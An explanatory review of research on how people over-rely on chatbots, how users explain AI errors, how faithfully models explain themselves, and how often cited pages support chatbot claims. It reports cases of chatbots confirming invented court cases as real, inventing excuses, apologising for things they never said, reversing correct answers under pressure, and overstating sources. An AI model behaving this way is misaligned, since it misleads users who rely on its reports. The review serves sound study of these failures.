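| 90% | 83% | 70% | 90% |
| 71% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

Group B is far better than group A at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it does worse than group A with the more accurate chatbot. It rejects an extra 50% of the wrong answers but also an extra 20% of the right ones, and a chatbot with 90% accuracy gives nine right answers for every wrong one. The groups do equally well when 0.5 × (1 − *c*) = 0.2 × *c*, where *c* is the chatbot's accuracy, which gives a *c* of about 71%.

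The same reasoning applies to any warning or lesson that makes users more suspicious. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a warning improves accuracy only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than nine times as much as it raises the rate for right answers. A warning that raises both rates equally helps only when the chatbot is wrong more than half the time. So suspicion helps only where errors are common or users can tell which answers are wrong.

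The agreement rate would hide all this. Group A agrees with 89% of the answers from the 90%-accurate chatbot, which looks almost ideal, but the group accepts four out of five of the chatbot's errors.

The example treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Over 100 questions with the 90% chatbot, group A accepts eight wrong answers and rejects nine right ones, while group B accepts three and rejects 27. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, group B does better after all. That could easily be true of questions about drug doses. Suspicion helps less on open questions than in the example, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

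### What can distort the results

People who repeat a chatbot's planted error may have already believed it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of anyway, and those who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many people who seemed to follow the chatbot might have given the same answer without it.

The comparison with people who worked alone is therefore more informative than the 79.8%. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those whose chatbot was set to give the wrong answer got 31.5%, about 14 points fewer. Many in the second group never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only those who did, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

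Asking participants for a first answer also accounts for their prior beliefs, but it changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step and that people may stick with their first guess. This could partly explain why the hotel-review participants so rarely switched.

Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in most everyday use. About half of the answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot were wrong. The classifier used by Schemmer and colleagues was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. Experiments use high error rates because 16 questions at 90% accuracy would yield only one or two errors per person. But people may respond to the error rate itself. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI systems and under-relied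 on less skilled ones. Acceptance rates measured with an unreliable chatbot may therefore be too low for a reliable one. The example of groups A and B is simplified because it keeps acceptance rates fixed.

Low stakes give participants little reason to think hard. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they would do better however often the chatbot erred. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and chatbot users rarely get feedback so quickly.

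Many experiments also prevent participants from checking answers. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids, so their results show how people judge an answer they can't look up. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave 77 people a search engine and asked them to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot that gave some false information. They then measured how much of the false information remained in the finished work.

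The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling and copying. Participants with higher over-reliance tended to skip the instructions at the start, paste whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's replies. Some questioned a false claim and then accepted it anyway. However, the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary, so some of this reliance came from the study's design.

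Someone's final answer also doesn't show why they accepted an error. They may never have doubted it, doubted it but not checked, or checked and missed the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance for this reason. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. This is a serious gap for research on folk theories, because they should affect scepticism first.

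Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is not enough to measure over-reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings explained only 18% of the variation. How often people follow recommendations also includes the times they follow good ones, which isn't over-reliance. Trust ratings are still worth collecting, because in Shaw and Nave's laboratory study people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Confidence is also a poor guide, since access to the chatbot in that study raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77% even though half of its answers were wrong.

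### Long conversations and slow harms

These measures work best when there is one question, one piece of advice and one right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that LLM use often doesn't fit this pattern. Someone planning a holiday over 20 messages might accept the chatbot's route and reject its hotel without noticing that its first reply had steered them towards one city, and no single decision would reveal the chatbot's influence.

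Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance throughout a conversation. Researchers could count the edits between a chatbot's draft and the user's final version, compare the meaning of both versions sentence by sentence, and track whether early suggestions shape later choices. Keeping most of a good draft is not over-reliance, so Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest planting errors and comparing how often people rely on answers with how often those answers are correct.

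When no answer is clearly right, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. Users would count as over-relying if they relied on the chatbot and didn't get the result they wanted, which might take weeks to become clear. This definition covers topics such as career advice, but it makes the measure depend partly on luck. A traveller who accepts the correct opening hours from a chatbot and finds the museum closed by a strike would count as having over-relied. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions, how confident they are, and, for personal advice, their well-being.

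Some of the harms that concern Ibrahim and colleagues would not appear in any single answer. People who routinely let a chatbot write or reason for them may lose those skills, even if every answer they accept is right. Others may come to depend on it emotionally. Writers who use the same chatbot may produce increasingly similar work, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which this effect persisted after the researchers took the AI away.

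Detecting a loss of skill requires testing people without the chatbot, before and after a long period of use. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on endoscopy suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from over-reliance on LLMs is still limited, and attribute this partly to the lack of suitable measures. They may be right, but it is still unclear how common these harms are.

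## How users explain a wrong answer

People who notice a chatbot's error often guess at the cause, and their guess can affect which answers they check next. Someone who blames the error on the topic being obscure may keep trusting answers about familiar topics. Most research on these explanations asks people about errors they noticed, so it leaves out the errors they accepted.

### Four explanations from engineering students

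Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students three open questions in autumn 2025: what fabrications they had seen, how they identified them, and whether they knew why LLMs produce them. Fifty-eight students gave a meaningful answer to the first question, 54 answered the second and 52 the third. Nine of those 52 said they were unsure. Of the other 11 students, five wrote that they did not know and six skipped the third question.

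The researchers found four mental models of why fabrication happens:

- The chatbot searches a database and makes something up when it finds nothing.
- It predicts likely words from patterns, and likely words are not always true.
- It doesn't understand what it is saying, so it can't judge whether it is true.
- It received a vague or incomplete prompt and filled in the rest.

Students who hold the search-engine model, a version of the retrieval view, expect a chatbot to fabricate answers, but only where its database has gaps. Twenty comments blamed the training data, and half of these mentioned gaps. This explanation is partly right, since language models do fabricate more about obscure subjects. But Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that it wrongly implies that complete data would end fabrication, when language models also make mistakes about well-documented facts.

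Most students blamed the way chatbots generate text, and over 40% of the comments on this theme described statistical prediction. Others said that a chatbot always has to answer. "I've never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer," one wrote. This belief gives the student a reason to doubt even a confident answer, and it resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers reward guessing.

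Students who blamed the chatbot's lack of understanding have a reason to doubt every answer equally, so the explanation doesn't help them choose which answers to check. Shoufan and Esmaeil endorse this explanation and add that LLMs cannot recognise uncertainty at all. That claim is too strong because the evidence is mixed.

A smaller group blamed prompting. Some explanations fell outside the four models, including one student's suggestion that the code contained errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil counted comments rather than students, and one student may have expressed several models, so their results don't show how common each model was among students.

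The students' accounts of how they detected errors are less reassuring than their explanations of them. Of 96 useful comments, 54% described noticing that something seemed off, for example because the answer was illogical or too general. The other 46% described some form of checking, but nearly a third of these checks consisted of asking the same chatbot again or asking how confident it was. Only about a third of all the comments described a check against something else, such as lecture slides or the result of running the code. Relying on whether an answer sounds wrong is an odd strategy, since several students had said that chatbots sound convincing when they are wrong.

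Fabricated or incorrect sources were the most common complaint, making up nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems. Shoufan and Esmaeil think this is because such errors are easy to catch. A student can check whether an article exists without knowing the subject, but needs expertise to spot a flaw in an argument.

The students all came from one institution and probably know more about software than most users. They described their own habits, and nobody tested whether they could detect errors. They answered online without supervision, so they could have looked up the causes or asked a chatbot, and one mentioned "doing some research" first. They also gave their names in an academic setting, which may have encouraged textbook replies about prediction. The search-engine explanation appeared anyway, so it may well be more common among people with less training. The coding is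 less certain than the reported agreement of about 93% for explanations suggests, because the second researcher reviewed the first one's codes instead of coding the answers independently.

### Nonsense, deception and blame

Less experienced users may not recognize that a chatbot has made an error. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, which gave them nonsensical replies, and then interviewed them. Those with a computer science background or regular experience of LLMs thought the system had made an error, while novices thought it was acting on its own. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but after the nonsensical replies people saw it as either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile.

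Few people would accept a nonsensical reply as correct, so the study by Rapp and colleagues is mainly relevant to how people treat later answers. A novice who thinks the chatbot has turned hostile might reject good answers. The novice might also learn to expect errors to look strange, and so trust a fabrication that looks normal. Both effects are only plausible, because the study examined people's impressions rather than their later reliance.

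In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied "deceptive answers", their term for false or misleading output, intentional or not. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US who had reported receiving such answers, and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024.

Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT did not deceive people intentionally. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Only six offered a reason for the errors. Three thought ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds coherent whatever the question, one thought it misread words in the prompt, and another suspected that its training data was wrong. The other six found the errors strange but couldn't explain them. Many users, therefore, probably have no explanation until someone asks for one.

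In the survey, 50% of participants held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. Someone who blames the designers could hold any theory of how the error arose, so asking people who is responsible doesn't show what they think caused it.

Participants most often reported oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (47%), while 16% reported fabricated stories. Fabrication may not have been rarer than the other problems, because participants chose from a prepared list and could report only what they had noticed. Users can spot an outdated answer when it omits a recent event, but they may never suspect a well-made fabrication. One interviewee asked for leading thinkers in marketing and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

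After catching errors, 54% of survey respondents carried on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always checked its answers. Most interviewees said they checked when the stakes were high enough to justify the effort. One, a solicitor, said he checked almost every response in detail but admitted that he would take the answer as the truth on unfamiliar subjects. He knew that ChatGPT made mistakes but felt unable to find them in those subjects.

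All but one of the interviewees tried to correct ChatGPT when it was wrong. Five saw no improvement, and the four who saw improvement had all given it explicit instructions. Saying only "you are wrong" to a chatbot expresses dissatisfaction but gives it no new information about the subject.

### Asking the chatbot what went wrong

Some users ask the chatbot itself to explain an error. In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Radboud University, 2025), Erdal looked for such exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal found 24 conversations in which users pursued an error over several messages, and analysed six closely. Users corrected the chatbot, tested it with questions whose answers they knew, asked it to confirm a suspected cause, or complained.

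One user noticed that ChatGPT had given the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid and asked, "did you hallucinate?" ChatGPT denied it and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user asked where that information came from, ChatGPT said there was no specific source. The user said they knew that AI systems are prone to hallucination, but still expected the chatbot to know whether it had hallucinated.

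Another user had begun by telling ChatGPT to act as an unrestricted persona and to make up an answer when it didn't know one. After getting several dead download links, the user asked whether these were fake websites it had made. ChatGPT said they were and apologised for misleading the user, who replied "Dick move dude" and left. ChatGPT's reply made the dead links sound like a deliberate trick, but the user's own instructions were a more likely cause.

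A third user complained after receiving three dead links to a laptop maker's support page. ChatGPT suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked", but Erdal points out that it had never checked any link.

A chatbot's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generates it in the same way as its other answers. The model works from the conversation so far, which shows what the earlier answer said but not what caused it. The conversation also includes the user's suspicion, so asking about a lie makes a confession more likely, and complaining about a broken link invites an excuse about links. Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The reply sounds like someone taking responsibility for a mistake, but the model has no memory of why it made the mistake.

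A chatbot's apology doesn't show that its previous answer was wrong. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot said that 9791 is not a prime number. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said, correctly, that 9791 is prime. When they asked again whether it was sure, it apologised for the correct answer and went back to the wrong one.

AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT apologising for advice it never gave. It apologised for telling the blog's author to plant radishes too late, and explained the reasoning behind this imaginary advice. When the author complained in a new conversation that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, it apologised for overlooking the giraffe's lack of business sense, though it may have been playing along with an obvious joke.

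In one WildChat conversation, a user discovered a false quotation by opening the cited source. The user had asked for ancient Greek texts about laurels for Olympic athletes, and ChatGPT quoted a passage from the travel writer Pausanias, with a link. The link worked, but the passage on the page described temple sculptures. When the user reported this, ChatGPT apologised and gave the same link with a longer version of the false quotation.

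These conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Erdal expects current chatbots with web search to produce fewer bad links. Most of the 24 conversations came from a search for repeated apologies, so they can't show how often chatbots apologise or users demand explanations.

### How accurately models describe their own processes

Newer models might explain themselves better, and researchers have tested this in several ways. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author's age and gender. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model the correct matches and asked it to explain its choices.

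DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. When it saw the answers without any background, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23%, against 33% for random guessing) and the highest average confidence (88%). Stereotyping may well have caused its errors, since it assigned the teenager's formal answer to an adult in 38 of 42 such sessions. But it gave that explanation only after learning the right answers, and its ability to diagnose the error did not indicate good judgement on the task. Lee used only three texts, which is enough to show that this happens but not how often.

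Models will also justify other systems' mistakes. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked older models to explain 20 clearly wrong actions each by a software agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each defended 16 of them, and a Gemini model defended 19. The prompt invited a justification, as does a user who asks "why did you say that?"

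In a stricter test, researchers ask a model what change to its input would have changed its decision, and then make that change. For example, a model that rejects a loan application might say that it would have approved the application if the income were higher, and researchers can raise the income and check whether the decision changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models struggled to suggest changes that were both small and effective. A large change will usually alter the decision but reveals little about what the decision depended on.

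*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better on such tests, but that one style of prompt made explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful to what the model did. A user who asks for a clearer explanation may therefore get one that is more convincing but less accurate.

Some evidence also suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model could learn to describe its own preferences accurately without being explicitly trained to, although this ability emerged much later than the preferences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations help predict their behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, by contrast, that LLMs lack access to the processes behind their outputs, and notes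 that a model's explanation can vary when the same input is repeated.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and calls the results mixed. In some studies, researchers planted hints about the answer in their prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before answering. Reading a chatbot's visible reasoning may therefore not reveal why it went wrong. People have similar trouble explaining their own choices. The review cites experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

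Current chatbots' explanations of their own behavior are probably sometimes meaningful, but a user can't tell an accurate explanation from an invented one by reading it. A record of searches displayed by the product is better evidence of whether the chatbot searched the web than the chatbot's own account.

Asking a chatbot how confident it is has a similar problem. For five of the six models in Lee's study, stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to accuracy, so high confidence should not reassure users. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* still suggests asking when an answer is important, because low stated confidence is a good reason to distrust it.

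### One invented article, five explanations

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a journal article on beekeeping in medieval Wales. The chatbot gives a title, two authors, a real journal and a summary, but a librarian finds that the article does not exist. The next day the student asks for an article on sleep and memory, and the chatbot invents another. Whether the student catches the second invention may depend on how they explain the first. Each explanation leads to a different prediction below, but Shoufan and Esmaeil did not compare what students believed with what they checked.

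If the student blames *missing data*, they will probably conclude that Welsh beekeeping was too obscure. Sleep and memory is a well-researched subject, so they see no need to check that answer and miss the error. They would have caught it if sleep and memory had also been an obscure topic. They might instead turn on web search to fill the gap, which could lead them to a real article.

A student who blames a *bad prompt* rewrites the request, perhaps asking for "real, peer-reviewed articles only, with a DOI", the permanent identifier publishers give each article. This may make the reference more convincing without making it real. The student can check the DOI, but a working link doesn't prove that the reference is real. PsyPost's *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate*, which covers a test of an older ChatGPT, reports that some DOIs led to genuine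 articles on unrelated topics. The student would discover this error only by following the link and comparing the titles.

Someone who suspects a *software bug* is likely to start a new conversation or wait for an update. They think the system normally works, so if the next reference looks fine, they assume the bug is gone. Asking several times could make them suspicious. One student in Shoufan and Esmaeil's study took changing answers as a sign that the model was guessing. But there are many real articles on sleep and memory, so getting a different one each time wouldn't show that the chatbot was guessing, and a chatbot could also give the same made-up reference every time.

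The student who thinks the chatbot was *guessing* has the best reason to check, because a guess can be wrong on any topic, however complete the reference looks. If they search for the title in a library catalogue or on the journal's website, they will probably learn within minutes that the article doesn't exist. But they may not search. They may think the chatbot guesses well on popular subjects, or they may only ask it whether it is sure.

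If the student believes the chatbot was *lying*, they might ask it, "Did you make this up?" It may answer yes, which would be correct in this case, but it might also answer yes about a real article, so the student has learned little. They might instead give up on chatbots altogether, which avoids the invented article along with any useful ones. Or they could distrust the chatbot and look up everything it cites, which would expose the error. Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argued for warning people that it lies. The word "lie" wrongly implies an intention to deceive, but a user who responds by checking sources is safer than one who correctly describes next-word prediction and checks nothing.

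## Users who think a chatbot looks answers up

People with the retrieval view think a chatbot finds an answer that already exists and passes it on, so they expect it to fail in the same ways as a library catalogue. A catalogue may lack an entry, or the entry may be out of date or contain a librarian's mistake, but it won't list a book merely because a reader asked for one. The database answer was the most popular in the Searchlight poll.

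Users who think a chatbot looks up stored answers will assume that its errors come from the stored information. A traveller with this view who asks about a museum's opening hours will reasonably worry that the hours are out of date. They will also find detail reassuring. "It opens at 10.30 on the second Monday of each month" sounds copied from a timetable, although a language model can produce an exact time as easily as a vague one. A link seems to confirm the answer, because it appears to show the record that the chatbot found.

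The belief that a chatbot looks answers up doesn't account for it inventing a source or misreporting a real one. The belief also lets users explain away signs of an error. A traveller who can't find the chatbot's timetable anywhere else can assume it is hard to find, and a user who follows a dead link to a museum's page can assume the museum moved it.

### Links as proof of accuracy

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed chatbot users in the United States and India about how they get information. Through Respondent, a research recruitment platform, it sought a wide demographic mix of adults who used a chatbot at least once a week and followed current events at least somewhat closely. Interviewees shared their screens and thought aloud while using chatbots of their choice, and walked the researchers through some of their past conversations. This let the researchers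 watch what people did with links instead of relying on what they said they did.

Most interviewees treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate. They typically opened the list of sources, or hovered over a link to see which site it led to, and judged the answer by the site. Few followed the links to check. One American saw no need to because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored, and others thought chatbots collected data from "sources like Google and YouTube".

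Users who look at the name of the site will catch an answer that rests on a dubious blog, but they can't tell from the name whether a respected newspaper published what the chatbot attributes to it.

The interviewees mostly noticed errors that people would expect if they thought a chatbot looked answers up. One asked for a college football schedule and received last year's. Another saw that every linked article dated from early 2024, and a third complained that the links on a fast-moving story were a month old. All three already knew the subject well, and they responded by writing a more specific prompt. Many interviewees remembered getting wrong answers, though few could describe one, and the experience hadn't discouraged them from using chatbots.

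Interviewees tried harder to check an answer when it contradicted what they believed or when a mistake would be serious. Some confirmed legal information with government sites or law firms, for example. The most common check was to ask a second chatbot, as one might consult a second library. Agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence, though, because both may have learned from the same text or found the same page. Other interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" references, which does nothing to ensure that the answer matches them.

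A few users had a better method, which was to ask the chatbot for good sources and then read those sources themselves. This works even for someone who believes a chatbot looks answers up, because they don't depend on the chatbot's account of the source.

Users can trust a chatbot's links without holding the retrieval view. Interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to, which is closer to the mind view. An investigator could distinguish the two views by asking users how an answer might be wrong when its source is right. Users who hold the mind view can answer that the chatbot misunderstood the page, but those who hold the retrieval view may have no explanation.

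CNTI declined to say how common any of this was, explaining that interviews of this kind can't show how often people do something. Its uses of "most", "few" and, once, "well over half" describe only the people it spoke to. Weekly users who follow the news may also pay more attention to sources than other people do. Nobody planted errors in the answers, so the interviews can't show how many false claims people accepted because of a link. Measuring that would require an experiment that adds sources to some answers but not others.

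### The lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a search engine

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, described in *Mata v. Avianca* how a lawyer came to rely on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted past decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for such claims. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had heard about it from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine".

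Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue his side, then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist, with many of the details that people associate with a record. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, for instance, had a docket number, a page reference in the standard series of federal reports and a panel of real judges. The docket number and page reference belonged to other cases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March without reading any of the decisions it cited.

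Two weeks later Avianca told the court that it couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. He had searched for the full text of *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, which by his own account he put down to a gap in the databases. If he had thought that ChatGPT composes its answers, a federal decision that nobody could find would have looked invented. Even his description of realising his mistake in May fits the retrieval view, since he concluded that there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects" of ChatGPT.

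He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. The model generated this confirmation the same way it had generated the cases, without looking anything up. But to someone with the retrieval view, asking the question is like asking a librarian to look at the shelf again.

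In May, Schwartz presented screenshots of this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. But in June he said he had asked only when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, and that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca raised it. Instead, when he ordered them to produce the decisions, they submitted ChatGPT's excerpts. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, and Schwartz had known facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases didn't exist but had avoided confirming it. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every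 judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

These findings weaken the case as evidence about folk theories. Schwartz described his beliefs while facing punishment and had good reason to present himself as misled. Castel rejected his claim that, until early May, he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. The belief that ChatGPT was a "super search engine" plausibly explains why Schwartz turned to it, but much less convincingly explains why he stood by *Varghese* after he, Avianca and the court had all failed to find it.

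### Later court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Charlotin includes a case when a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The total therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. The database also covers false quotations from real cases and real cases that a party misrepresented, so some entries involve no invented case.

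The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

But part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 in late December 2025. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the current total for earlier years. If Robert's figures are grouped by decision date, Charlotin has added more than 200 older cases since that article, and the counts for recent quarters may also grow.

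The database doesn't record what users believed. Someone may cite an invented case because they think a chatbot looks cases up, because they think it knows everything, or because they are short of time. But some products make the retrieval view very natural, because users get an AI response when they type a question into a search engine. A blog post by guestposter (2026), *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British crown prosecutor who cited a precedent that didn't exist. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

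Lawyers who use specialist tools have even more reason to think so, because these products do retrieve legal documents. They still hallucinate at rates of 17–33%, according to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Several of Charlotin's April 2026 entries list such a product as the tool involved.

### How often chatbots search

The retrieval view is partly right about any chatbot that can search the web and add what it finds to the model's input. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. The chatbots had searched the web in about 6% of exchanges. The current share is probably higher, because searching became more common over time on all four platforms and some of the conversations date from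 years when it was rare. Questions about travel led to a search more often than questions about health.

How often a chatbot searches also depends heavily on the model. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, half of them prompts that had originally led ChatGPT to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The belief that a chatbot looks answers up would therefore be much more accurate for some chatbots than for others, and a user who switches between them may not realise this.

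Searching usually improved the answers, but not always. A judge model scored answers to the same prompts, with search on and off, for factual accuracy out of five. For the prompts that GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search for, its answers scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude's answers scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41).

### How often the cited page supports the claim

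A chatbot's link can fail because the page doesn't exist, is about something else, or is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Current chatbots are fairly good at avoiding the first two problems but much worse at avoiding the third.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether links worked. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages classed as invented may have been real.

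Their results show that the retrieval view can be a poor explanation for a dead link. About seven in ten dead links from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had no archived copy, compared with about one in three from OpenAI's research agent. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had one. A user who assumes that the page has moved would therefore usually be right with some products but wrong with others.

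Amani and colleagues found far fewer invented links, 1–2%. They studied newer models as well as old conversations, and they counted a link as invented only if the website reported that the page didn't exist, whereas Rao and colleagues also counted failed connections.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared claims with the pages cited for them. Fourteen models wrote research reports with links, and a judge model checked whether each page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time, depending on the model.

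In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems, including some current ones, for a subtler fault they call smoothing, where a report's conclusions are stronger or broader than its own sources justify. The table gives the share of conclusions with at least a material degree of smoothing on one of their four question sets.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
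|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited page supports the claim | 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, 48% for GPT-5.4, 39% for GPT-5 Mini |
| Amani and colleagues | The citation right after a claim supports it | 30–46% of claims |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Conclusion is materially stronger than the sources | 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 93% for Gemini Deep Research |

The figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 30–46% is less alarming than it looks, because many of the other claims were supported by another link in the same answer or by a page the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the chatbot had retrieved.

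Onweller and colleagues may also have been too strict. When a link came at the end of a passage, they applied it to all the unlinked sentences before it, so a sentence could fail because it was checked against a page cited only for a later one. They also counted uncertain cases as failures.

The smoothing figures depend heavily on the judge model. A person who reviewed a sample agreed with only 62% of its decisions to flag a conclusion. Applying that share to Claude Opus 5.5 would lower its rate from 52% to about 32%, which is still too high to treat a link as proof. Any overstatements the judge missed would raise the rate again.

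More searching can make a chatbot's citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools while researching a report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. To a user with the retrieval view, a long report with dozens of links still looks better researched than a short answer with two.

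### Why a real link can accompany a false sentence

About 95% or more of the addresses cited in the donated conversations came from search results, so the model only had to copy them. But it writes the sentence accompanying each link token by token, drawing on the retrieved text and whatever its weights make likely. The retrieved text makes that sentence more likely to be faithful to the source, but doesn't guarantee it.

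Chatbots often cite web pages without retrieving the full text. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the records of two systems and found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the other pages, Luna used short extracts from its search tool, typically fewer than 600 characters long. For example, an extract from a museum's website might read "Open daily, 10 to 5" but omit the next line, which limits those hours to July and August. The chatbot would then tell a traveller in November that the museum is open every day, and link to the museum's own site.

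Giving the models the full pages or instructing them not to claim more than the evidence supports helped only modestly. Doing both worked much better, cutting the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Failing to read the sources is therefore a large part of the problem, but Sonnet 5 still overstated a quarter of its conclusions with every page in its input.

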